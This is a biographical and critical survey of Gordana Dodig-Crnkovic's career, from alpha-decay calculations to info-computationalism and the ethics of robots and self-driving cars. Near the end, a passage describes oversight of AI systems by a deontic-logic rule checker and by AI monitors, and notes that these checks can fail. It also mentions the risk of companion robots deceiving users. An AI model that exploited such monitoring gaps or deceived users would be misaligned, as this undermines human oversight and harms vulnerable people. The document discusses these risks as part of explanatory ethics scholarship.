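# Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic: career from nuclear physics to the philosophy of computing

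## Training and research in theoretical nuclear physics

Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic is a physicist and computer scientist who works on the philosophy of computing and the ethics of autonomous machines such as robots and self-driving cars. She has doctorates in theoretical physics (1988) and computer science (2006), and has been a professor at two Swedish universities, Mälardalen University and Chalmers University of Technology. The philosophy of computing studies what computation is, what it can explain, and what follows from its use. The philosophy of information, a closely related field, studies what information is and how it connects to meaning, truth and value. The philosopher Luciano Floridi set out its programme in the early 2000s.

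The fullest source for her degrees is an undated biography on the *Advisory Board* page of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. The newsletter writer camilocs mentions her years in industry in the introduction to an email interview with her, *Entrevista a Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic*. Her Chalmers University of Technology profile page, *Gordana Dodig Crnkovic*, lists her publications and present titles.

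| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1979 | MSc in physics, University of Zagreb |
| 1983 | Licentiate (a research degree below the doctorate) in theoretical physics, Zagreb |
| 1984 | First listed paper, on alpha clustering, with F. A. Janouch and R. Liotta |
| 1985 | Paper on alpha-decay rates in polonium |
| 1988 | First doctorate, in theoretical physics, most probably from Zagreb |
| 1989 | Last listed paper in nuclear physics |
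| About ten years, probably the 1990s | Safety analyst for ABB Atom |
| 2002 | MSc in computer science, Mälardalen University |
| 2003 | First listed paper in philosophy |
| 2006 | Second doctorate, in computer science, Mälardalen |
| 2016–2020 | Project on morphological computing (information processing by the form and material of a body), with funding from the Swedish Research Council |
| 2026 | Professor emerita at Chalmers and senior professor at Mälardalen, with six publications listed for the year |

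Her 1979 thesis was on the cluster-vibration model of the nucleus. This was a local subject, as Paar wrote about the model in *Generalized Vibrational Intensity and Selection Rules (GVISR)* at the Rudjer Boskovic Institute in Zagreb, where Dodig-Crnkovic spent about a decade. Paar described many nuclei in terms of two simple kinds of motion, the motion of the few particles in the outermost shell and slow vibrations. The model couples a small cluster of the outer particles to the vibrations. Such a cluster need not be an alpha particle, but by 1983 alpha particles had become her subject, and her licentiate thesis was titled "Alpha-particle Formation Mechanism and Alpha Decay".

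### Formation and escape

In alpha decay, a heavy nucleus emits an alpha particle, which is two protons and two neutrons bound together. Nobody can predict when a particular nucleus will decay, but each nuclear species has a fixed half-life, which theorists want to calculate. They usually work with the decay width, Γ = ħ/T, where T is the average lifetime and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A calculated width that is ten thousand times too small therefore gives a half-life that is ten thousand times too long.

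The nuclear force holds an alpha particle inside the nucleus, but once the particle is outside, electric repulsion from the remaining protons drives it away. An energy barrier separates the two regions, and under classical physics the particle lacks the energy to get over it. In the late 1920s George Gamow showed that quantum mechanics gives the particle a small chance of passing through the barrier. According to Qi, Liotta and Wyss (2018), in *Recent developments in radioactive charged-particle emissions and related phenomena*, Gamow's theory accounted extremely well for the relative rates of different decays but could not give the absolute rates. Gamow had assumed that the alpha particle already existed inside the nucleus and struck the barrier a certain number of times a second, and physicists who applied the theory adjusted that number to fit the measured rates.

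The protons and neutrons (nucleons) in a nucleus move more or less independently, and four of them have to come together at the surface before an alpha particle can escape. The decay rate therefore depends on the chance of formation as well as the chance of escape. The chance of formation is much harder to calculate, because it involves the joint motion of many nucleons.

In the 1950s a physicist named Thomas derived an expression for the width that contains both. The method is to draw an imaginary sphere around the nucleus. Inside it the theorist has to solve the full nuclear problem. Outside it there are only two bodies, the alpha particle and the nucleus left behind, and they repel each other electrically. The radius of the sphere, R, is the "channel radius". If A(R) stands for the formation amplitude, the formula is

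Γ = (ħ²R/μ) × P(R) × |A(R)|²

Here μ is the reduced mass of the two fragments, P(R) measures how easily an alpha particle at distance R gets through the rest of the barrier, and |A(R)|² measures the chance of finding a fully formed alpha particle at that distance.

The sphere has no physical counterpart in the nucleus, so any R beyond the reach of the nuclear force should give the same width. As R increases, less of the barrier remains and P rises steeply, while the chance of finding an alpha particle there falls steeply. Qi and colleagues show how the two changes cancel in the simpler case of a nucleus that emits a single proton. Beyond the nuclear force, the amplitude must have the form A(R) = N[G(R) + iF(R)]/R, where F and G are the two standard solutions for a particle under electric repulsion and N is a constant. The escape factor is P(R) = kR/[F(R)² + G(R)²], where ħk is the momentum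 of the emitted particle. When both expressions are substituted into Thomas's formula, R cancels, leaving Γ = ħ²k|N|²/μ.

This works only if the calculated amplitude has the right shape at the surface and beyond, which it did not in the early calculations. Theorists in the 1950s used the shell model, which places each nucleon in an orbit and describes the nucleus as a mixture of such arrangements, called configurations. With the computers of the time, they could include only one configuration. The decay rates they calculated were four to five orders of magnitude too small, which led some physicists to doubt the shell model. An amplitude calculated from a single configuration also falls off incorrectly with distance, so the two factors no longer cancel and the result depends on the choice of R.

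Some authors concluded that the formalism was useless. Qi and colleagues call this a confusion. They are right about the formula, but anyone working with a poor wave function had a real difficulty and could improve the fit to experiment just by changing R.

### The polonium calculations

Dodig-Crnkovic worked on how the alpha particle forms, and polonium-212 was a natural test case. This nucleus has 84 protons and 128 neutrons. When it emits an alpha particle, it becomes lead-208, whose 82 protons and 126 neutrons completely fill their nuclear shells. To a good approximation, the alpha particle therefore consists of the four nucleons that were outside a compact core, so a theorist can concentrate on those four.

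Her first listed paper, a four-page article from 1984 with Janouch and Liotta, dealt with alpha clustering and absolute decay widths in spherical nuclei. *Absolute Alpha-decay Rates in Po Isotopes* (Dodig Crnkovic, 1985), a longer study, covered polonium nuclei with different numbers of neutrons. The Chalmers catalogue lists her as its only author, but the entry probably leaves out co-authors, since Janouch and Liotta co-wrote her 1984 and 1989 papers on the same subject.

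The 1985 calculation started from two-nucleon states that already included the correlation between the partners, whereas an ordinary shell-model calculation starts from nucleons in separate orbits and adds the forces between them afterwards. The most important force here is pairing, an attraction that favours nucleons moving in matched pairs. Pairing between neutrons, between protons, and between a neutron and a proton all played a fundamental part in bringing the four nucleons together. With pairing properly included, the calculated widths rose by several orders of magnitude, about as much as the one-configuration calculations had fallen short, and agreed reasonably well with the available measurements.

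A modest pairing force can change the rate so much because it spreads each pair over many configurations whose contributions to the alpha particle add up instead of cancelling. As an illustration, suppose that a proton pair is spread evenly over 30 configurations, each of which would contribute the same amplitude, a, alone. Each then carries a weight of 1/√30, so the total amplitude is 30 × a/√30 = √30 × a, and the probability is 30 times what a single configuration would give. If the same holds for the neutron pair, the combined factor is 900. Real configurations contribute unequally, and those involving high-lying orbits matter especially because they reach further out towards the surface.

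Her thesis, *On Alpha-decay and Alpha Clustering* (1988), addressed the channel radius directly. She calculated the half-life of polonium-212 with harmonic-oscillator functions, the wave functions of a particle on an ideal spring. These are convenient to compute with but die away too fast at large distances, which is a problem because alpha decay depends on what happens at the surface of the nucleus. Combining a great many of them can compensate, so she used a large configuration space. Clustering then emerged in the calculation as an effect of the nuclear interaction. She found that once a four-particle cluster had formed on the surface, there was a broad region in which the ratio of the theoretical to the experimental half-life no longer depended on the channel radius.

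She concluded that the old difficulty goes away if one describes alpha decay as the break-up of an initial state in which clustering has already occurred. The proton-neutron interaction was decisive for a stable cluster. The forces among protons and among neutrons can produce a proton pair and a neutron pair, but another interaction has to hold the two pairs together.

The flat region is good evidence that the wave function had the right form at the surface, since a wrong one would have made the ratio drift. Qi and colleagues note that physicists have often used independence of R to check such calculations. This tests consistency, but a ratio can be constant without being close to one, and the thesis abstract gives no figure for how close the calculated half-life came to the measured one. Polonium-212 is also among the most favourable heavy nuclei for such a calculation, because it has four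 nucleons outside full shells.

The last of the physics papers is *An exact shell-model treatment of Alpha-clustering and absolute Alpha-decay* (Dodig Crnkovic, Janouch and Liotta, 1989). "Exact" in a title like this normally means that the physicists solved the problem without further approximation within a chosen set of orbits, though the choice of orbits still limits the answer.

These papers belong to a long effort by many groups. The 2018 review calls the gain from adding configurations dramatic, and attributes much of the progress after the first failures to that step and to methods borrowed from the theory of superconductivity. Liotta co-wrote the review, so it is partly a participant's account of research to which he and Dodig-Crnkovic had contributed. Still, it acknowledges that calculating the formation probability from the nucleons up remains very hard, and that many physicists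 still prefer simpler formulas with adjustable parameters.

### The awarding university

Sources disagree about where she earned her 1988 doctorate. The Lifeboat Foundation biography and camilocs both give the University of Zagreb. The biography adds that it was in the Department of Physics at the Faculty of Science, and gives the thesis title as "On Alpha Decay". A results page from Avhandlingar.se, a Swedish index of dissertations, lists the thesis under Chalmers, with the longer title. Her staff page at Mälardalen University mentions a PhD in physics but doesn't name the awarding university.

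The attribution to Chalmers looks like a cataloguing error. The thesis is in Chalmers's online portal of research publications, but so is her 2006 thesis, which she defended at Mälardalen, so a thesis in the portal is not necessarily a Chalmers thesis. The portal's cover sheet for a chapter she co-wrote (Rubegni, Penzenstadler and colleagues, 2023, in *Owning Your Career Paths*) describes a collection of Chalmers research since 2004, whereas the thesis dates from 1988. The portal's entry for the 1985 polonium paper dates only from October 2017. Most likely someone added her early work in bulk after she joined the university, and the Swedish index then wrongly listed Chalmers as the awarding institution.

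Zagreb is therefore much more likely. This is not proven, because both sources for it are biographical notes of a kind that usually relies on information from the subject, and neither is a University of Zagreb record. The difference in title is unexplained, though it may only be a matter of abbreviation.

### Industry and the move to Sweden

camilocs divides her career into decades. She spent the first in physics at the Rudjer Boskovic Institute and the second in industry, with the Swedish company ABB, as a safety analyst for its nuclear business, ABB Atom. The Spanish text has *analista de seguridad crítica*, which probably renders the English "criticality safety". That is the work of making sure that nuclear fuel in storage or transport cannot start a chain reaction. If so, the job drew on her training as a nuclear physicist, but on a more practical side of the subject than the structure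 of polonium.

She probably moved to Sweden around 1990 or a little later, if her ten years at ABB fall between her last listed physics paper, in 1989, and her master's degree from Mälardalen in 2002. The Chalmers University of Technology list has no publications between 1989 and 2003, which is consistent with working in industry, although a list filled in long afterwards could easily miss some. Her Swedish contacts may be older than the move. Liotta was at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm when he co-wrote the 2018 review, but that does not establish where he or Dodig-Crnkovic was working in 1984.

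She returned to university research in a different discipline, computer science, and wrote her 2002 master's thesis, "Computer Science in a Theory of Science Discourse". In 2003 *Minds and Machines* published her article "Shifting the Paradigm of the Philosophy of Science", whose subtitle linked the philosophy of information to "a New Renaissance".

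## The 2006 doctorate at Mälardalen and the position it set out

Dodig-Crnkovic was a senior lecturer in computer science at Mälardalen when she wrote her second thesis, *Investigations into Information Semantics and Ethics of Computing* (Dodig Crnkovic, 2006). One half is a theory of what information and computation are, and the other is about privacy and surveillance. She studied for it on a scholarship from the Knowledge Foundation, a Swedish research funder.

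The motive she gives at the start continues the argument of her 2003 article. She writes that physics was long the ideal of science, and that well-known philosophers of science such as Karl Popper, Rudolf Carnap, Thomas Kuhn and Alan Chalmers had studied it. She thought attention was now moving to computing. A physical theory describes and predicts, whereas a computing system such as a robot can also act on the world, adapt to it and learn from it. Philosophers could use computers to test their ideas. She also hoped computing would give scientists and scholars in the humanities somewhere to meet, since specialisation had left research communities like villages cut off by mountains.

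Her four philosophers are good evidence that physics shaped the philosophy of science in the twentieth century, but no evidence that computing has taken its place. She is fairly careful about this. She writes that computing is "scientific" in a different way from physics, and that it cannot be reduced to a science because it is also close to technology, philosophy and art.

### Courses, advisors and a mailing list

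Much of the thesis grew out of teaching. In 2003 and 2004 she helped organise a national course in the philosophy of computer science. The network behind it had eight members from four Swedish universities, and a correspondent at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing. She described the course in a talk to Swedish computer scientists titled *Bildning* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2006), the Swedish word for education in the broad sense of forming a cultivated person.

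The course met for six days between January and May 2004. Floridi opened it with a three-hour lecture on the philosophy of information. That afternoon Lars-Göran Johansson, a philosopher at Uppsala University, spoke about physics as an "ideal science", and the next morning Dodig-Crnkovic lectured on the foundations of computability. Later sessions covered research methods, simulation and ethics, including the ethics of AI. To pass, participants had to attend, hand in at least 15 pages of notes, and write a research paper for a small conference on the last day. By Dodig-Crnkovic's count, ten papers from the course had appeared in journals, conference proceedings or doctoral theses by June 2006.

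Her four advisors all either belonged to the network or lectured on the course. Björn Lisper was the main advisor and Jan Gustafsson the co-advisor, both from her department. Johansson advised her on philosophy, as Jan Odelstad of Gävle University, who worked on both computer science and philosophy, had done in the first years. The entry at avhandlingar.se also names Lisper, Gustafsson and Johansson.

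She tried out the material on philosophers before publishing it. At Uppsala she presented the theory of information to the seminar in theoretical philosophy in November 2002 and again in September 2005. In October 2005 she presented the work on privacy to the seminar in practical philosophy. She had therefore started on the subject by 2002, the year of her master's degree in computer science.

Another influence was Foundations of Information Science (FIS), an email list on which researchers from many disciplines discuss what information is. In the acknowledgements, she thanks its members, including Pedro Marijuán, Rafael Capurro and Søren Brier, and says she met some of them at a Paris conference in 2005. On 12 September 2006, Dodig-Crnkovic told the list that the thesis was out and that readers would find "many reflections of FIS exchanges in it". The list had spent that summer debating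 classical and quantum information. Andrei Khrennikov, a mathematician at Växjö University, ended his summary of the debate by insisting that information is no less real than mass or charge. That claim is close to what she needed for her own theory, but she did not tell the list which of her ideas came from its discussions.

### Information as structure, computation as change

Dodig-Crnkovic organised her own questions around a list of eighteen open problems in the philosophy of information that Floridi had published in 2004. The first questions on the list are what information is, what its dynamics are, and whether a single unified theory of information is possible. In answer, she defines information as structure and computation as the change of that structure. These definitions are the core of info-computationalism, which she presents in the thesis as a "unified dual-aspect theory".

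When Floridi defined the field in 2002, he described computation as an especially important part of the dynamics of information. Dodig-Crnkovic went further by identifying computation with those dynamics and applying both terms to the whole physical world, whether or not any person or computer is involved.

The idea is easiest to see in the form that a physicist might use. Suppose that s(t) is the complete state of some system at time t, and that a rule F turns each state into the next:

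s(t + 1) = F(s(t))

In her terms, the state is information, and the step from one state to the next is computation. A description needs both, because a rule needs a state to work on and the state would never change without it.

She uses this pairing to join two claims about the universe. Pancomputationalism is the claim that every physical process is a computation, and in her version the universe continually computes its own future states. Paninformationalism is the claim that the universe, at its most basic physical level, consists of information. She treats them as complementary views of the same physical reality, and relates them to how physicists describe light as both a wave and particles.

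The comparison with light is loose. Experiments that show light's wave behaviour tend to hide its particle behaviour, and vice versa, whereas any ordinary physical description includes both a state and its change. The relation between information and computation in her theory looks simpler than wave-particle duality and does not need the analogy.

A bacterium swimming towards food shows how the definitions apply to a living thing. *Escherichia coli* is too small to compare the concentration of a nutrient at its two ends reliably, so it compares the present with the recent past:

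1. Nutrient molecules bind to receptors on the cell's surface.
2. The bound receptors make an enzyme inside the cell less active, so the cell contains less of an activated messenger protein.
3. That protein makes the cell stop and tumble in a random new direction. With less of it about, the cell swims straight for longer.
4. Other enzymes slowly attach small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, which brings the activity back to normal. The number of tags therefore reflects the concentration a short while ago.

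As a result, the cell keeps going when conditions are improving and changes direction more often when they are not. By Dodig-Crnkovic's definitions, the pattern of bound receptors, tags and messenger proteins is information, and the reactions that alter the pattern are computation. This unprogrammed process is an example of natural computation, meaning computation that occurs in nature or that engineers model on natural processes. The same definitions apply to the motion of a single molecule or the behaviour of a whole colony, and she speaks of computation at different "levels of granularity".

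### Knowledge as a natural process

If organisms process information in this way, researchers can study knowledge as a natural phenomenon, an approach philosophers call naturalised epistemology. Dodig-Crnkovic describes a chain from data to information to knowledge to wisdom, in which simple structures organise themselves through computation into more and more complex ones, without a designer.

She also needed to answer another of Floridi's problems, how data come to mean anything. Her account relies on interaction, whereas one traditional answer is that something inside an agent represents the world by corresponding to it, as a map does. The chemical tags on the bacterium's receptors look nothing like a nutrient, but they matter to the cell because they affect where it goes next. On this view, meaning depends on an agent and its circumstances. But calling a bacterium and a scientific theory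 structures produced by computation does not explain how evolution got from one to the other.

She worked out the consequences for scientific knowledge in a conference paper, *System Modeling and Information Semantics* (Dodig Crnkovic), which deals with empirical models such as simulations of physical systems. She holds that these models can in general be adequate but not true. A modeller should therefore ask whether a model is valid and suits a well-defined context, and may draw sound conclusions from it even if it is not literally true. The harmonic-oscillator functions in her 1988 thesis are a good example, though not one she gives.

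She does not give up on truth altogether. She writes that if truthlikeness comes in degrees, then the history of inquiry is one of steady progress towards the truth. But degrees of truthlikeness would only allow one model to be nearer the truth than another. They would not guarantee that later models are nearer than earlier ones.

### Computation beyond the Turing machine

A Turing machine, described by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1936, is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that such a machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following definite rules. Citing natural computation, Dodig-Crnkovic argues that computing has to go beyond this limit.

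The weak version of this claim is that Turing's model leaves out much of what natural systems do. In the standard picture, a machine receives its input, works on it without further interaction, and stops with an answer. A bacterium never stops with an answer, because its surroundings keep changing, partly through its own movements, and its success depends on how well it copes from moment to moment. The strong version is that some natural systems can solve problems that no Turing machine could solve, however long it ran.

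The bacterium example supports only the weak claim. Biologists can simulate the bacterium's chemistry on an ordinary computer as accurately as they need to predict its behaviour, so nothing in the example exceeds what a Turing machine can calculate. The same is true of most familiar cases of natural computation. They give good reason to broaden the concept of computation, and her emphasis on interaction fits that reading. Showing that nature can compute more than a Turing machine would require a different kind of evidence.

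Dodig-Crnkovic's broader concept of computation lets her say that pancomputationalism does not require a digital universe, though the two ideas often go together. In a digital universe, space, time and every physical quantity come in smallest units, like the pixels of an image. If pancomputationalism required this, a discovery that space is continuous would refute it. On her definition, computation is any change of informational structure, and a structure can change smoothly as well as in jumps. Analogue computers, which represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages, already work this way.

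Quantum mechanics gives her a case with both features. A quantum bit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, has two possible measurement results, 0 and 1. Before the measurement, two numbers a and b describe its state, where |a|² is the probability of getting 0, |b|² is the probability of getting 1, and

|a|² + |b|² = 1

The numbers a and b can vary continuously, but the result is always one of two values. She concludes that pancomputationalism is entirely compatible with this mixture of analogue and digital, though many people believe otherwise.

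Her conclusion follows from her definition. It also removes one of the few ways physics could have counted against the view, since the view is now compatible with both a digital and a continuous universe. Critics of pancomputationalism have worried about this kind of breadth.

### Privacy, surveillance and trust

The ethics half also came partly from her teaching. Swedish computing degrees largely followed an international curriculum from two American professional bodies, the ACM and the IEEE. Dodig-Crnkovic pointed out in her talk that Swedish degrees usually omitted professional ethics, although it was compulsory in that curriculum. Her fifteen-lecture course on the subject at Mälardalen covered moral theories, whistle-blowing, privacy, intellectual property and the risks of technology, and included a guest lecture on nuclear non-proliferation.

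Her main case in the thesis is information privacy, including privacy at work, which she grounds in human dignity and personal integrity. If privacy belongs to a person's dignity, employees do not lose it by using their employer's computers. An employer who wants to read their email then needs a better justification than owning the equipment, which it could cite if privacy were only a matter of property.

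She then discusses protections, including fair information practices, a family of principles that dates back to the United States in the 1970s. Typical principles are that people should know what records an organisation keeps about them, be able to correct mistakes, and have a say before the organisation uses the records for a new purpose. She also considers legislation, and wants engineers to build legitimacy into systems from the start so that people have grounds for trusting them. In the email case, a designer might have the system scan for malicious attachments without letting a manager read the messages. Such decisions take technical knowledge, and she argues that computing professionals have to help the public understand how the technology works and what it does in practice.

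She combined ethics and theory in one thesis because of pragmatism, the philosophical tradition that ties meaning and knowledge to action. In her view, meaning depends on context, and an agent in a context has to decide what to do as well as what to believe, so rational agency requires ethical judgment. Computing makes this connection more pressing because its products themselves act in the world.

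This is a reasonable argument for computer scientists to study ethics, but its link to the theory of information is weaker. Someone could accept everything she says about dignity and workplace surveillance and still reject the idea that the universe computes. An employer also could not decide what to do about email from her theory of structure and change alone.

### The defence

The thesis has a main text of just under 100 pages, followed by a bibliography and five papers. She told the mailing list that the doctorate was in "Computing and Philosophy", although Chalmers University of Technology lists it as computer science.

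Floridi was the opponent, the outside expert who questions a Swedish doctoral candidate in public, at the defence in Mälardalen's Beta lecture hall. He was an obvious choice because much of the thesis responds to his list of problems, but he already had a connection to her, having taught on her course two years earlier. Floridi holds that a statement about the world has to be true to count as information, which is hard to reconcile with her preference for adequacy over truth. He later cited her among the critics of his account of information and considered such criticism unjustified.

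The exact day of the defence is uncertain. At least one online index dates the thesis to 2005, which must be wrong, because she signed the acknowledgements in September 2006. Mälardalen's entry for *Investigations into Information Semantics and Ethics of Computing* gives October 2006. Floridi gave a seminar at the university, *A Subjectivist Interpretation of Relevant Information*, on 29 September (Floridi, 2006). If he made only one trip, the defence was probably within a few days of that date, and October may be the month in which the university registered the thesis.

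## Professorships at Mälardalen and Chalmers, and work on the ethics of autonomous machines

Dodig-Crnkovic was a senior lecturer at Mälardalen in 2006. She later became professor of computer science there, and professor of interaction design (the study of how people use digital products) at Chalmers. No university page or publication record gives the year of either appointment, so the dates can only be inferred.

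An old staff page at Mälardalen University lists her as professor of computer science and does not mention Chalmers. The latest book it lists is from 2013, and her next edited books came out in 2017. *Preparing Next Generation of Software Engineers for Future Societal Challenges and Opportunities* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2015) gives her affiliation in September 2015 as Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg. If the staff page was up to date, she became a professor at Mälardalen between late 2006 and 2015 and joined Chalmers between 2013 and 2015. The affiliation does not show what post she held at Chalmers, so she may have become a professor there later.

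Her retirement is just as hard to date. She is now professor emerita at Chalmers and senior professor at Mälardalen, a title that Swedish universities usually give to retired professors who keep working. A newer staff page at Mälardalen includes papers up to November 2024 and still lists her as a professor at both universities, but its biography may be older than the list of papers.

The University of Gothenburg also lists her as emerita in interaction design. It runs the Department of Computer Science and Engineering jointly with Chalmers, so the two entries most likely describe one post.

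### Teaching and supervision

At Mälardalen she taught formal languages and automata theory, the mathematics behind Turing machines and programming languages. She also taught research methods, scientific methodology, and computing and philosophy. She developed the university's first professional ethics course in 2003. By 2015 it had become a course for doctoral students, who wrote a research paper and led a class discussion. Three of them, who were working in industry, used their papers as thesis chapters. The topics were software testing, the ethical attitudes of development teams, and motion capture.

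At Chalmers she taught Research Ethics and Sustainable Development, a compulsory course for all doctoral students. In an earlier version, groups discussed general topics such as diversity and publishing ethics. Later, students applied a list of possible ethical concerns to their own thesis projects, considered who had a stake in them, and wrote an essay for other students to review. Dodig-Crnkovic reports that this change made students much more engaged, which is plausible, but she gives no figures.

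Dodig-Crnkovic argues that engineers can and should teach ethics instead of leaving it to philosophers. In her view, the basic principles of ethics are the same in every field, but computers create situations that no existing policy covers. This is a good reason to involve people who understand the technology, but a weaker reason to do without philosophers, because spotting a new problem and reasoning well about it are different skills.

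She was the main supervisor of two doctoral students, Markus Wallmyr, who has finished, and Tobias Holstein. Dissertations.se, an index of Swedish theses, lists theses connected with her on how operators of farming, forestry and construction vehicles get information, and on user interfaces in cars, which are almost certainly Wallmyr's and Holstein's. She has served on the IT Faculty Board and on the AI Ethics Committee of the Chalmers AI Research Centre, but the dates are not on record.

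### Robots with responsibilities

Her first paper on sharing moral responsibility with robots, written with Daniel Persson, came out in 2008. In March 2010, Baran Çürüklü, Dodig-Crnkovic and Batu Akan presented a two-page paper, "Towards Industrial Robots with Human-like Moral Responsibilities", at a conference on human-robot interaction in Osaka. Factories have traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences and cut the power when somebody enters. These measures can't protect a person who has to work at the same bench as a robot, so the robot's own behaviour has to be safe.

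She was more cautious about existing robots than the term "human-like" suggests. In a book chapter, *Floridi's Information Ethics as Macro-Ethics and Info-Computational Agent-Based Models* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2011), she wrote that they were mainly complex electromechanical tools with no capacity for moral responsibility. She expected future machines to be much more intelligent and responsive, and proposed that engineers build "artifactual" responsibility into them, an artificial counterpart of the human kind.

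The best argument for this is that designers can decide in advance what a conventional machine will do, but cannot foresee all the decisions of one that goes on learning after it leaves the factory. Such a machine may also act too fast for a human supervisor to step in. It therefore needs some means of keeping its own conduct within ethical limits.

In her view, designers, producers, users and maintenance staff share responsibility with the machine, and so does the society that reacts to the results. Suppose a robot arm learns a quicker movement that passes close to a worker's head. The robot should slow down when it detects the worker, the operator should report the incident, the manufacturer should correct the software, and the regulator should check whether other factories have the same problem. Each response makes an accident less likely. Nuclear safety, where she had worked for about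 ten years, also relies on several layers of protection.

The chapter also connects her ethics more closely to her theory of information than the 2006 thesis did. Floridi's information ethics treats a moral action as a pattern of information processing. Dodig-Crnkovic proposes studying such patterns with agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. Researchers could use such a model to test, for example, whether accidents fall when operators report near misses, but they would still need another source for ethical premises, such as how much safety is worth compared with other goods.

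### Self-driving cars

Dodig-Crnkovic then applied this approach to self-driving cars, together with Holstein and Patrizio Pelliccione, a software engineering researcher. Much of the public debate was about the trolley problem. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) traces the problem to the philosopher Philippa Foot, who in 1967 imagined a tram heading for five people on the track, and describes a modern version with an automated vehicle in place of the tram. The car cannot stop in time, and its software has to choose between, say, hitting a group of people and swerving into one pedestrian.

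Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione call this "grossly misleading" in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (2018). Philosophers construct the dilemma so that every answer is bad, whereas engineers work on problems that have better and worse solutions. Their longer treatment, *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* (2021), adds several objections. The dilemma assumes that the car has exact information about where everyone is and what will happen next, but a real car has only uncertain estimates. Some versions also require the car to distinguish between people by traits such as age, which would be unlawful discrimination. And a well-designed car should detect a risk early and slow down before it has to make such a choice.

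They also reject basing designs on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a car should spare. They argue that cars should not imitate human drivers, because human error causes 94% of serious crashes. That American figure refers to the last failure before the crash, so it does not mean that automation would prevent 94% of these crashes.

These are good reasons not to design a car around the trolley problem, but designers still have to decide how to divide risk between people. A car passing between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry can move slightly to either side, and moving away from one puts the other in more danger. Such situations are far more common than unavoidable fatal choices, and they fit the authors' preference for real engineering problems.

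Their example is a car in heavy weather. The navigation system shows a street ahead and the radar shows that it is clear, but the camera detects an obstacle. The software has to combine these readings, and engineers decide beforehand how much weight to give each one.

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why this is an ethical decision. Let p be the probability that the obstacle is a real person, H the harm of hitting that person, and B the harm of braking hard for nothing, which might cause a collision from behind. If braking would prevent the accident, the car should brake when

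p × H > (1 − p) × B

or, rearranged, when p > B/(B + H). Engineers who consider hitting a person 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop should make the car brake when the probability is above 1 in 1,001. If they consider it only 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 101. At a probability of 1 in 500, the first car brakes and the second drives on.

The estimate of p depends on the equipment. Laser sensors work well in varied weather but were very expensive, while cameras and ultrasonic sensors are cheaper but less reliable in rain. The 2021 chapter cites a study by Combs and colleagues of accidents in which pedestrians died. Sensors could have detected the pedestrian in under 30% to over 90% of the cases, depending on the technology, though detecting someone does not guarantee stopping in time.

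The 2018 paper concludes that choosing a cheap component could be ethically unacceptable if errors might kill people. This is a sound warning against saving money at the expense of safety, but it does not specify how much a manufacturer should spend. The best sensors may make the car so expensive that few people buy it, and more people would then keep driving themselves. The 2021 chapter acknowledges the cost problem and notes that new technology often becomes cheaper quickly.

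Dodig-Crnkovic has also worked on multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores each option against several weighted criteria. She co-wrote a 2016 paper on including ethical criteria in the analysis and a 2026 paper, with Fei Sun and Damir Isovic, on using the method in AI governance. The method requires people to state how much weight they give to safety and cost, but they still have to choose those weights themselves.

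Testing is another problem. The 2018 paper cites an estimate that a car would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show statistically that it fails less often than a human driver. Changing a single line of software might mean restarting the count. By 2019, Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles on roads, less than a thousandth of that distance, and 7 billion in simulation. Fleets have driven much further since, and minor crashes are common enough to provide evidence sooner than fatal ones. But the paper's point about updates still matters, because old test results are useful only if the new software behaves similarly.

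Updates also create a conflict between safety and security. A car with no network connection is the hardest to hack, but it cannot quickly receive a fix for a dangerous fault. Privacy can also conflict with safety. If cars used signals from phones to detect pedestrians, people without phones might be more likely to be hit.

The authors collected such problems in a list of requirements, from safety and transparency to fairness and environmental sustainability. They drew on existing guidelines and on discussions at public events and with experts. *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione, 2021) extended the list to medical, military, industrial, social and entertainment robots. Almost all the requirements applied to these robots too. The main addition was the psychological effect of companion robots,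 including the danger that they deceive vulnerable users. The three authors also ranked the requirements independently for each type of robot, and their rankings differed. With only three raters, all of them authors, the results give little evidence of how other people would rank the requirements, but the differences support the authors' view that a list of principles cannot replace judgment in a particular case.

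### Delegating responsibility

Dodig-Crnkovic writes only briefly about the larger dangers of AI. Her 2015 paper on engineering education lists "possible unintended consequences of AI" among the world's existential challenges, alongside global warming and risks from nanotechnology and biotechnology. She wants institutions to anticipate harm, not merely react to it, by studying possible scenarios and learning from experience. She also wants universities to teach engineers about the social effects of their work. She does not say how AI might cause a catastrophe or how likely that is.

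*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2025) presents her current view of responsibility. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treated responsibility as a social role. On his account, societies hold people responsible because doing so encourages good behaviour, and they can do this without first settling the question of free will. Dodig-Crnkovic and her co-authors conclude that an AI system can also occupy such a role without being conscious or having intentions. Humans design, oversee and update the system, and the system is responsible for carrying out its tasks ethically.

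They illustrate this with a design by Gianfranco Basti, one of the authors, and Vitiello. It has two stages:

1. During training, developers add ethical constraints to the goal that the system pursues. A financial trading system, for instance, would maximise profit only within limits on where the money comes from and where it goes.
2. Before the system acts, a separate program checks the decision against written rules, such as those in the European Union's AI Act. This program uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and people can inspect each step of its reasoning.

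The second stage lets an auditor see why the program allowed or blocked a decision, even if nobody understands how the trading system reached it. However, the program depends on the information it receives. If the trading system misidentifies the owner of an account, the program may approve a forbidden payment. Someone also has to turn the law into precise rules, but laws often use words such as "appropriate" that require judgment. The article describes the design but reports no test of it.

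The paper also suggests using other AI systems as monitors, since humans may be too slow, and requiring several systems to agree on critical decisions. This would help most if the systems failed in different ways, because monitors trained on similar data might all miss the same mistake.

### Can a machine be responsible?

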